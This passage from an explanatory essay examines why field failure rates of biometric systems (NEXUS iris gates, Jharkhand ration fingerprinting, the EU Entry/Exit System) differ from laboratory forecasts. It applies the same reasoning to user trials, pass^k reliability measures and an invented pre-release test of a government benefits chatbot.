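| The gate or network failed, and the log recorded a rejection | 160 |
| It rejected somebody using a colleague's card | 100 |
| The worker called a guard instead, because the reader usually fails for her | 600 |
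| The worker came in through a loading door for some other reason | 1,400 |

Removing the colleagues' cards and the equipment faults leaves 500 biometric failures in 37,900 genuine uses, or 1.3%, which is lower than the forecast. But the log omits 600 visits by workers who have given up on the reader. Counting those visits as failures gives 1,100 failures in 38,500 uses, or 2.9%, and adding the gate and network faults raises the field failure rate to 3.3%. The log's 2% matched the forecast only because its errors cancelled out.

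If the log doesn't show who was at the door, rejected impostors may be counted as failures, which raises the apparent failure rate. Accepted impostors count as successes, which lowers the rate slightly and hides a security problem. Guards can correct the first error by checking identity after each rejection, but correcting the second requires checking some acceptances too. If they check 300 random acceptances and find no impostors, impostors could still make up as much as about 1% of acceptances by the Rule of 3, or about 370 of the month's accepted visits.

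The recorded failure rate is usually too low when people give up or use another route, because the people the reader works badly for have the most reason to avoid it. A counter at each entrance would show how many visits are missing from the log. The manager also needs to know why each visit is missing, because the 1,400 visits through the loading door were not failures.

### Nine years of iris scans

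The log of NEXUS, a Canadian border programme, has several of these gaps. NEXUS lets pre-approved travellers cross between Canada and the United States with fewer checks, and it used iris recognition. Researchers used the log to study whether an iris reference gradually stops working as it ages.

According to MITRE, a laboratory study by Fenker and Bowyer in 2011 compared irises from 43 people and found more false non-matches between images taken two or three years apart than between images taken less than six months apart. *IREX VI* (Grother, Matey and colleagues, 2013) then used a border log to estimate rates of change for up to 122,000 frequent travellers over as long as nine years, and found no widespread ageing effect. The border log seems the better evidence because it covers thousands of times as many people.

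Bowyer and Ortiz (2015), in *Critical examination of the IREX VI results*, objected that the log was missing the records that would have shown ageing. Iris software commonly measures the *Hamming distance* between two irises, which is the share of their encoded features that differ, so a lower distance means a better match. The log had no matches with a distance above 0.27.

A small invented example shows what this does. A traveller makes five visits in her first year and five in her eighth, and ageing adds 0.06 to every distance:

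| | Distances | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.186 |
| Year 8, all visits | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.31 | 0.246 |
| Year 8, as logged | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.230 |

The log shows a rise of 0.044 instead of 0.06. It also contains no failures, although the reader rejected her on one visit in five. Truncated regression, a statistical method, can account for the missing scores when estimating the rise, and Bowyer and Ortiz argued that NIST should have used it. But the method relies on assumptions about the missing scores. The better remedy is for the software to record every attempt, including failures.

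Deployment records should also number the attempts. The NIST analysis mixed distances from first, second and third attempts. If a traveller fails twice and then opens her eyes wider, only the good score from her third attempt remains, so performance would look stable even if travellers needed more retries over time.

The log can also record the wrong person. *Found a good match* (2018) reports that for nearly a decade NEXUS used a variation of *1-to-first* search to save time. The software compares the traveller's iris with one stored iris after another and stops at the first that is close enough, without checking whether a later one is closer. If the roughly 450,000 people in the records NIST received were searched in random order, the software would make 225,000 comparisons on average before reaching the right person. If one comparison in ten million produced a false match, about 2% of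 travellers would get through under somebody else's name.

The real false match rate may have been far lower. Bowyer and Ortiz say only that the number of impostor matches was small but unknown. Impostor matches also obscure the effects of ageing, because a stranger's score doesn't depend on how long ago the supposed traveller enrolled. Asking travellers to scan a membership card as well would show which matches were wrong, and comparing saved images with the whole list would also help identify them.

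Grother, Matey and Quinn of NIST replied with a paper rejecting all seven of Bowyer and Ortiz's criticisms. Even if the NIST researchers are right about the statistics, no one can use a log without failed matches to work out how often travellers were rejected.

NIST also examined images of 217 people from the Notre Dame studies and, according to Biometric Update, attributed most of the reported ageing to systematic changes in pupil dilation. If that is right, the laboratory forecast was too pessimistic because conditions had drifted between sessions. But Bowyer and Ortiz point out that NIST's definition of iris ageing covers only part of what ISO means by template ageing. A gate can reject a traveller because of a change in her pupils even if her irises haven't aged.

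Ortiz and Bowyer later studied a similar set of NEXUS records. According to Identity Week (2016), they found that location, season and lighting complicated the analysis so much that naming any single cause for changes in the scores would be speculative. A record of the light level at each gate might have resolved some of this uncertainty.

### When a few people make most of the visits

Frequent users account for a larger share of the NEXUS records than their number suggests. NIST received 7.7 million log entries. One of its analyses kept only left eyes with at least ten transactions spread over four years or more, all taken with one camera model. That left 29,654 eyes and about two million entries, an average of 67 per eye. At most 7% of the travellers therefore supplied about a quarter of the log.

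The selection was reasonable because nobody can measure a trend from two visits. But someone who crosses the border 67 times has had a lot of practice, and someone the gate kept rejecting would probably have stopped using it. The *IREX VI* report also leaves out medical conditions and injuries, which it notes can affect recognition rapidly and severely. A finding that frequent, healthy travellers keep matching is therefore much less useful to a traveller with an eye disease than to an operator deciding whether everybody must re-enrol.

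Heavy users can distort a simple failure rate as well. Suppose 100 commuters each use a gate 200 times a year and fail 1% of the time, while 900 tourists each use it once a year and fail 10% of the time. The log has 290 failures in 20,900 visits, or 1.4%, but the average failure rate per person is 9.1%.

The failure rate per visit and the failure rate per person are both correct. The first helps the operator decide how many staff to put at the gate, and the second describes what a typical user can expect. Calculating the second requires a log that shows which visits belong to the same person, though it can use a random code instead of a name. Where rejected people come back and try again, as at a ration shop, the rate per visit can overstate how often a typical user is rejected.

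### The Jharkhand experiment

Even a complete log of a biometric system does not show what would have happened without the system. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The experiment covered the country's largest social protection programme, which supplies subsidized food through local shops. The state was introducing machines that compared a customer's fingerprint with the record held under her Aadhaar number, to stop dealers from selling the grain elsewhere and claiming that poor households had received it.

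Muralidharan and colleagues studied 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. They randomly chose 87 where shops would get the machines first, while shops in the other 45 continued without them for the time being. The researchers then surveyed about 4,000 households drawn from the official list of beneficiaries, so the sample included people who never reached a fingerprint scanner. They measured the value of the food that households received, regardless of what the machines recorded.

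On average, households in areas with the machines received about as much as households in areas without them, though collecting it cost them slightly more. The machines alone did not reduce corruption. But for households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment, the value of what they received fell by about 10%.

These were nearly a quarter of the households. If nothing changed for the others, the average loss would be a little over 2%, which a survey of this size could easily miss. As with the warehouse's 1.95%, the overall figure looked harmless even though one group had a loss.

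The households that lost benefits did so because two government records were not linked. This problem existed before anyone scanned a finger, and a better matching algorithm would not have fixed it. But the result doesn't show that fingerprints matched well for everybody else, because any listed member of a household could collect the food. A grandmother with worn fingertips could send her grandson, unless she lived alone.

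Several different failures can send a customer home without food, and a log of fingerprint comparisons is a poor guide to most of them:

| What went wrong | What the comparison log contains | What would identify the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The ration card has no linked Aadhaar number | Nothing | The list of eligible households, checked for missing links |
| The machine can't reach the server | Nothing, or an unfinished transaction | A record of connection failures |
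| The scanner gets no usable print | Possibly an error code | A count of every press |
| The print does not match | A rejection | An identity check and a try with another finger |
| The shop has no grain | A successful match | Asking the household what it received |

The last row mattered in the second stage of the reforms. The state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have, and cut new deliveries accordingly. Corruption then fell substantially, but so did the amount households received, presumably because dealers who were short of grain passed part of the shortage on to them. This evidence is weaker than that from the first experiment because the state did not randomize the change, so the researchers had to rely on comparisons over time.

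Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. This figure is not a fingerprint failure rate, because it includes the effects of administrative decisions and gives the same weight to someone who lost a month's food as to someone who lost a year's.

The same caution applies to Aadhaar's national records. The authority's 2012 trials found a 96.5% authentication success rate with one finger and up to three attempts, but its success rate later fell to 88%. Failures seem to have more than tripled, from 3.5% to 12%. But rejections in deployment may include mistyped numbers and people using someone else's number, which raise the failure rate. Counting a series of attempts as a success if any of them succeeds that day lowers it. Without a cause for each rejection, nobody can tell how much of the 12% came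 from fingers that the system should have matched.

### Queues at European borders

The European Union's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU with a digital record that includes a face image and fingerprints. Border posts began using it in October 2025, and the rollout drew many complaints. Ingham (2026) reports in *Stop pretending the EU's new border system works, airports chief tells politicians* that Stefan Schulte, president of the airports' association ACI Europe, blamed the system for hours-long queues and missed flights. The European Commission defended the system's performance, according to the aviation news service CAPA.

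Long queues harm travellers, but they don't measure how often the biometrics fail. Suppose four desks handle a flight of 240 people at one minute each, which takes an hour. If the new system adds a minute per person to collect fingerprints and a photograph, the last passenger waits two hours, even if every capture succeeds the first time. Failed captures would lengthen the queue further, but so would a second flight landing early or an officer going off sick. A missed flight shows that the process failed somebody, but to calculate a failure rate, an airport would have to count everyone who had to use the system and record the reason for each delay.

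Those counts have a large gap. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that authorities were switching the system off when there were too many travellers for it to handle, so border posts did not collect biometrics from the people passing through at those times. The missing hours are the busiest ones, when travellers are most rushed and staff have least time to help.

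For example, suppose 6,000 travellers arrive in quiet hours, when capture fails for 3%, and 4,000 arrive at the peak, when it would fail for 8%. If the post switches the system off at the peak, it will record a failure rate of 3%, although the rate for all travellers would have been 5%. If the post also recorded when the system was off and how many people crossed in that time, analysts could at least see that the 3% describes only 60% of travellers.

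Some countries may not supply a full record. *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full checks indefinitely. If the countries having the most trouble are the ones that delay, figures from the rest will make the system look better than it would be everywhere. *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 airlines and airports asked for six changes, including more enrolment before travel. That could shorten the queues, but some captures would then fail at home, where no border officer would see them, and a fair comparison would have to count those failures too.

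The Zimbabwean health survey is a better model for such records, although it was far smaller. Its staff noted the cause whenever somebody couldn't register a fingerprint, so its managers could see that new scanners would help far more than new matching software.

### When the field does better than the laboratory

Practice is the simplest reason a laboratory forecast might be too pessimistic. ISO/IEC note that people used to a device tend to have fewer false rejects and failures to acquire, and to get through faster. A trial in which each volunteer uses the warehouse reader once will overstate the failures of employees who use it 500 times a year. But in the cafeteria study, fingerprint quality improved only among people who could see their scores, so an operator shouldn't count on practice alone.

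Help from staff also matters, especially at enrolment. In the Zimbabwean health service, only about 0.1% of clients failed to register their fingerprints, and the rate in a laboratory could not have been much lower.

Technology also improves between the test and the installation. A buyer relying on results for the oldest voice recognition system that Harrington and colleagues tested would have expected far more errors from the newer ones than they made. A site benefits from such improvements only if it installs the newer software, and an update can also make things worse for some users. If the operator has saved images from people who had trouble before, it can test the update on those images before installing it.

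Forecasts have also overestimated how many people are impossible to match. The official estimate was 2%, but Hicklin and colleagues found nobody in their US border records who failed every time. Good quality control probably contributed to this result, but so did the choice of frequent travellers, so it is hard to say how much was due to the system.

A voluntary programme's average error rate can fall because frustrated users leave, even if the system works no better for anyone. Suppose 1,000 travellers join an iris scheme, and the gate fails 100 of them 30% of the time and the other 900 1% of the time, for an average of 3.9%. If half of the 100 leave, the average drops to 2.5%. If all of them leave, it drops to 1%, which might well be lower than the laboratory forecast.

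The overall failure rate can fall because people who failed often have left. To tell this apart from real improvement, the operator has to follow everyone who joined in the same month, including those who left. If the people who stayed fail less often in their sixth month than they did in their first, then practice, staff help or better software has probably made a difference. If their rate hasn't changed, the operator should telephone the people who left and ask why they stopped coming.

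## What tests with real users show about language models

Before people use a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers usually test it on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. This laboratory test resembles a technology evaluation of a fingerprint algorithm, because the questions already exist and nobody has to use the product. In real use, someone with a bad headache has to decide what to type and then what to do about the answer.

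Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied large language models (LLMs) in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written cases. Participants named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

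Bean and colleagues assigned people at random to four groups and collected 600 answers from each. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
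|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | about 47% (estimated) | not significantly different from model users |

The 47% is an estimate because the published comparison is in odds. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. If a third of the model users named one, their odds were 0.5, so the control group's odds were 0.88, which means about 47% of that group named one. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions on the doctors' list.

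Part of the drop from 95% to under 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that lists five conditions has five chances to be right. Participants listed only 1.33 on average. Level of care is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer, and the gap there is much smaller. The models alone averaged 56.3%, and the difference between Llama 3 alone and its users could be due to chance.

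### Where the exchange broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. Given the full case, the models named one 94.9% of the time on average. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one only about 69% of the time, and participants then included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the user had a useful suggestion, and by at least 34 more afterwards.

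Some of the first loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors handle this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy written case and what a patient actually brings the "preformulation gap". It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the accepted one for 66.

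In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary model with one that asks the user for context before answering, and they preferred the second on helpfulness and several other measures. Because they were rating conversations, the study doesn't show whether the second model helped them make better decisions.

The models in the Oxford trial also made mistakes of their own. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

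The second loss came when people had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

In the trial, users adopted at most about half of the model's useful suggestions (34.5 / 68.6 ≈ 50%). If a newer model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and that share stayed the same, at most about half of users would name a relevant condition, hardly better than the 47% who did so with a search engine. A better model could also raise the share, for instance by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list.

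Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, ran a test in which participants did no typing. In March 2024 they showed 600 people in Germany symptoms that real patients had described in their own words. Each participant chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, read a prepared answer, and chose again.

| Correct choice of care | Before | After |
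|---|---|---|
| Read an answer from ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Read a result from Ada, a symptom checker | 53.2% | 64.5% |

People who read ChatGPT's answer did no better than before, so poor typing can't fully explain the Oxford result. Similar people did benefit from Ada, but the 64.5% figure may overstate Ada's performance in the field. A researcher and two assistants independently entered the symptoms, and participants saw the result that most of them got. At home, a worried patient would have to answer Ada's questions herself.

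The Oxford results also leave out people who never got a reply. A technical fault made GPT-4o and Llama 3 time out, and the researchers replaced the 98 participants affected. Replacing them makes sense in a study of medical advice, but an operator would have to count them as field failures. If the four groups were about equal in size, the 98 were roughly one in eight of everyone assigned to those two models.

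Nobody in the trial was ill. If the chatbot asks whether her neck is stiff, a real patient can check, but a participant reading a written description can't. A real patient may also be frightened and in pain. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

### Exam scores, simulated patients and newer models

Testing 1,298 people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They picked 236 questions about the conditions in the ten cases, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But for several combinations of model and case, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time.

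The other test replaced each participant with a second language model, told to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real users. They also behaved too much alike to reveal much about which users will fail. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions showed no relationship to which cases real people found hard.

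The three models in the trial are now old, so 34.5% is not a sound forecast for a chatbot in late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has completed a similar trial with later models. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and compared DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models with a search engine, but its registry entry gives no results.

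That trial's rules would also make its results hard to apply to everyone. Participants needed a good record of completing online surveys. The researchers excluded people who answered "don't know", and people who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek or under three with the search engine. Some quick finishers were probably careless, but others may have given up on the chatbot, and an operator would want to count those people.

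Several 2026 studies have tested newer models without real users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three sometimes understated how urgent a case was and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases.

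*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and other recent models with exam-style multiple-choice questions and with patient-style messages that they could answer freely. The format changed how often the models appeared to understate the urgency of a case. Some failures in an exam-style test may therefore come from the test itself, and a model could do better in an ordinary chat than on the test.

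*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviewed four studies of how well language models judge urgency. Patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of them.

### People who write differently

Someone who writes in a dialect or a second language, or makes many spelling mistakes, may get worse advice than the average user. The user trials provide little evidence about this. Bean and colleagues required participants to speak English. They asked about education and fluency and checked whether these distorted the comparison between groups, but their headline rates combine all participants.

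If 5% of participants in the Oxford trial were not fluent in English (an invented share), the three model groups would have included about 50 of them. Suppose 34% of fluent users and 20% of non-fluent users succeeded. A tester would need about 150 of each to have a good chance of detecting that difference, according to the formula for comparing subgroups.

Kopka and colleagues required participants to be proficient in German. The participants were about 31 years old on average, and 55% had a university degree, so they were probably younger and better educated than most people who need a doctor. The Chinese trial's survey requirement would tend to exclude people who struggle with written questions.

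*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, covers four studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules, so it doesn't show how language models perform with real users. One of the studies recruited 4,456 people for a smartphone app but could check the app's accuracy for only 126.

A tester can rewrite one medical case with spelling mistakes, or add a line saying that the patient left school at 14, and see whether the advice changes. This would isolate how the model responds to the writing, but it wouldn't show which symptoms a real person with little schooling leaves out or how she understands the reply. The simulated patients in the Oxford study were instructed to use simple, everyday language, and they still represented real users poorly.

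### Right once or right every time

At the warehouse door, an employee needs one success in three tries. A chatbot user often asks once and acts on the answer, and a company that has a model process thousands of invoices needs nearly every answer to be right. Researchers therefore use two measures for a model that answers the same question *k* times:

- **pass@k**: the probability that at least one of the *k* answers is correct
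- **pass^k**: the probability that all *k* answers are correct

If each answer has a probability *p* of being correct and the tries are independent, these are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each of four independent tries, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4) and a 66% chance of succeeding every time (pass^4). The same model looks almost perfect or quite unreliable, depending on which figure its developer reports.

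Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used both measures on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change things like names, word order or layout. The researchers, who work at Google, had 18 models answer every question six times. They then calculated what would happen if they drew four of the six answers at random:

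| Correct answers out of six | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. For the strictest measure, a model has to give 16 correct answers, four to each question in a family. On that measure the five models averaged 86%. These are the results for four of the 18:

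| | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If mistakes were scattered at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The best models do much better because their mistakes are concentrated in a few questions, which they repeatedly get wrong.

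For the same reason, asking again hardly helps. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 2.2% of questions wrong on one try. If its errors on each try were independent, it would get about one question in four million wrong on all four tries, but it gets 2.1% of questions wrong all four times. Fingerprint attempts are correlated in the same way, though less strongly, which is why cubing the failure rate for one attempt gave too low a figure.

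Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because in nearly every family the models get at least one of the 16 answers right. That seems too generous, because the 16 answers cover four different questions, and a user who asks only one of them isn't helped by a model that can answer only the other three. In the researchers' own breakdown, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure comes from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

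Small changes to a question can greatly affect whether language models answer it correctly. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Together, the 18 models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 tries for the other three variants combined. A user who happened to ask that version would get wrong answers from most of these models, so switching to another company's product probably wouldn't help.

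The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong at least once, so the 86% is not a forecast for everyday use. The four volunteers, who worked without calculators or other tools, also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' rate, and all four got the right answer on only 86 of the 136 originals.

The results also depend on settings that an operator might change. When GPT-6.2 Astra has less computing time for reasoning, its single-try score drops from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its score on all 16 tries drops from 92.4% to 74.3%. An operator who looked only at single-try scores before switching to the lower setting would miss most of the loss.

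Unlike many biometric tests, the exam counts a refusal or an empty answer as a failure, so a model can't improve its score by declining to respond. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score on all 16 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a commercial model on invented patients with symptoms described in Japanese. Settings that reduced the randomness in the model's answers made them more repeatable, but it still recommended too little care in urgent cases. A patient who asked again for reassurance could therefore get the same bad advice.

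### Following one person through many questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tested models without users, so its results show which questions models repeatedly get wrong but can't show which people they repeatedly fail. Identifying those people requires a study that follows each person through many tasks, and the Oxford trial had at most two per person. If everyone had the same 34% chance of naming a relevant condition, about 44% of people with two tasks would fail both by chance.

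Logs from public chatbots are much larger but often don't identify repeat users. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom-checking website, between January and August 2025. Visitors could choose a structured questionnaire or a chat with a language model. The study counts only completed sessions, so it leaves out visitors who didn't finish. Someone who came back ten times with the same problem could also appear as ten sessions.

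The studies that follow individuals are small. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients kept diaries of how they used chatbots while seeking medical care. The researchers had started with 42 people and excluded ten because their entries were too brief or irrelevant. This may have removed people who wrote little because they got little out of a chatbot.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors each made 16 decisions about skin problems, before and after seeing a model's advice. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that some of the advice was wrong. Accuracy rose overall, but doctors also followed some of the wrong advice. Sixteen decisions are enough to identify a doctor who nearly always follows bad advice, but too few to rank the doctors precisely, because the standard error for someone who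 is right 75% of the time is about 11 percentage points.

Two other studies found clear benefits for people using a model. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), doctors working from health records diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly on their own and 60.9% with the model DeepSeek-R1. With Deep-DxSearch, the specialized system the study introduces, they reached 69.1%. Doctors are better able than the public to judge a model's suggestions, and because these doctors had the records, they didn't have to work out which symptoms to mention.

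In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), seven junior doctors assessed the same cases before and after seeing DeepSeek's diagnostic suggestions, and senior experts scored their reports without knowing who had written them. The average gain was 0.836 points, with a standard deviation of 0.219. In a group of seven, those figures mean that every doctor gained at least 0.3 points, so the average described the whole group reasonably well. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time, though the people in Germany who read ChatGPT's answers also had a second look and didn't improve.

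Both results are encouraging for people who start with low scores, but neither shows that weaker users gain more than stronger ones. A before-and-after comparison can wrongly suggest this, because some people who score low on a first set of cases were just unlucky, like some of the warehouse workers on their first five mornings. They will tend to do better on a second set even without a chatbot. To find out whether the chatbot helped, the tester needs a similar group of low scorers who do the second set without it.

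## Planning a pre-release test of a general AI system

Suppose a government department has built a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. The chatbot correctly answers 95% of the 400 written questions in a benchmark. Before release, the department wants to know how often people will end up with the right answer, and whether the chatbot will keep failing some of them. The department can follow roughly the same steps as someone testing a fingerprint reader.

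This department is invented, but Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) is a real counterpart. It runs GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that uses official guidance to answer questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports a test in which 99 people each attempted five timed tasks.

### Users, tasks and conditions

The department first lists who will use the chatbot and for what. A description like "anyone, about benefits" is too vague to test, so the department chooses five common tasks: checking whether a pensioner can get a top-up, reporting a change in income, claiming for a new baby, getting support as a carer and challenging a decision. Benefits advisers agree on the right answers before the test. Every extra task lengthens the session, but a short list leaves most uses untested. If real users later ask many questions unlike any of the five, the department chose the wrong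 tasks.

Participants also need a situation to ask about. Their own would be the most realistic, but an adviser would then have to work out the right answer for each person. A written summary of an invented situation takes less work, but it contains only the relevant facts, which real claimants have to pick out for themselves. The department compromises by giving participants mock payslips, letters and bank statements.

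The department then lists the input conditions, such as which device participants use, whether they type or speak, and whether anyone interrupts them. Participants use their own phones at home, so the department can't repeat the test exactly, but it keeps the same version of the chatbot throughout. If participants write long, tidy messages and real users later send only six words, the test conditions were too easy.

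The department recruits six subgroups of 100 people. Recruiting through libraries, advice centres and disability organizations takes longer than using an online panel, but a panel would miss many of the people who most need help. A quota that fills slowly is an early sign of trouble, because staff may then relax the criteria or settle for fewer people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 40 people for most groups but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

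### Retries, people who give up and records

A try is one conversation, which ends when the participant writes down an answer, starts again or gives up. Each task allows up to three tries. A fingerprint reader shows people when it has rejected them, but a chatbot usually can't detect that its answer is wrong, so participants decide for themselves whether to ask again. Telling them about their mistakes would show how well they can recover, but would make the final failure rate too low. If nearly everyone uses all three tries, even after a correct answer, they may think the staff expect it.

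The results include everyone who starts a task, so closing the window or losing the connection counts as a failure. Some phone and network faults will therefore count as chatbot failures, and staff need time to record the reason for each failure. There should be 3,000 outcomes, five for each of the 600 people. If the results contain only 2,850, somebody has left out 150 tasks, and those are unlikely to be a random selection.

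The department stores each person's results under a random code so that it can count how many people fail most of their tasks, which an average would not show. Linking sensitive conversations in this way requires consent and a deletion date. Staff also record whether the person believed the final answer.

### The results

These are the invented results. A final failure is a task that ends with a wrong answer or none.

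| Subgroup of 100 people | Tasks failed on first try | Tasks failed in the end | Tasks ending in a wrong answer the user believed | People who failed at least three of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the traits below | 12% | 8% | 6% | 1 |
| Over 70 | 20% | 14% | 9% | 3 |
| English as a second language | 22% | 15% | 12% | 3 |
| Difficulty reading or writing | 30% | 24% | 18% | 10 |
| Screen-reader users | 25% | 20% | 4% | 18 |
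| Old or small phone | 14% | 9% | 6% | 1 |
| All 600 people | 20.5% | 15.0% | 9.2% | 36 (6%) |

The final failure rate is three times the benchmark's 5% error rate, but equal quotas for the six groups exaggerate this gap. If the groups, in the table's order, make up 60%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 2% and 5% of users, the forecast final failure rate is 11.2%.

Retries reduced the number of failures by about a quarter. This is a net figure, because someone who doubts a correct answer may ask again and get a wrong one.

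The two groups with the most failures have different problems. If everyone who has difficulty reading or writing had the same 24% chance of failing each task, about nine of the 100 would fail at least three tasks. Ten did, so the difficulty seems to be spread across the whole group, and simpler wording might help most of its members.

For screen-reader users, equal chances would produce about six such people, but there were 18. If all 18 failed all five tasks, they account for 90 of the group's 100 failures. A single fault could explain this, such as one brand of screen reader not reading out the chatbot's replies. In that case, rewording the replies wouldn't help these people.

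The groups also differ in what happens after a failure. Screen-reader users usually knew they had no answer and could phone a helpline. People with reading difficulties mostly believed the wrong answer, so they might never claim the money they were due.

### What 100 people per subgroup can rule out

If nobody in a group of 100 had failed most tasks, the true share of people who would fail most tasks could still be as high as about 3%, by the Rule of 3. In two of the groups, one person in 100 did fail most tasks, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%.

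ISO/IEC's formula puts the standard error of the average failure rate at 2.0 percentage points for people with reading difficulties, which gives an approximate 95% range of 20% to 28%. For screen-reader users, whose failures are more concentrated, the standard error is 3.8 points and the range is about 12.5% to 27.5%.

Groups of 100 people are large enough to reveal big differences. Detecting that 20% of one group fail most tasks, compared with 5% of another, takes about 70 people per group. Detecting a difference between 10% and 5% takes about 430 per group.

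A trial of this size cannot rule out rare disasters. If none of the 600 participants received advice that would have led them to lose their home, the true share could still be 0.5%, or 5,000 people out of a million users. All these margins apply only to the five tasks in the trial.

### Deciding on a release

The department set three release criteria before the trial, each of which every subgroup has to meet:

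- the 95% range for final failures stays below 20%
- no more than 10% of tasks end in a wrong answer that the user believes
- no more than ten of the 100 people fail most tasks

The chatbot fails the first two criteria for people with reading difficulties, the first and third for screen-reader users, and the second for people with English as a second language. It would have passed a single limit of 15% on the overall failure rate, since the forecast is 11.2%.

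When strict criteria delay the release, people whom the chatbot would have served well have to keep waiting on the phone while the department works on the problems. The criteria don't work if managers relax them after seeing the results, or if they were so loose that every plausible result would have passed. After making changes, the department should retest with new participants from the three groups, and with some from the other groups in case the changes made the chatbot worse for them.

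The last step is a limited release. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes how GOV.UK Chat became available in the government's app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that staff could watch real use before the launch in May. Releasing a system this way limits the harm from an undiscovered fault, but people who find an unannounced feature may be more confident with technology than later users.

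An earlier test used Apple's TestFlight, so it couldn't include anyone who had only an Android phone. Its 641 users asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, or about four each, which is too few to show reliably which users the assistant repeatedly fails to help.

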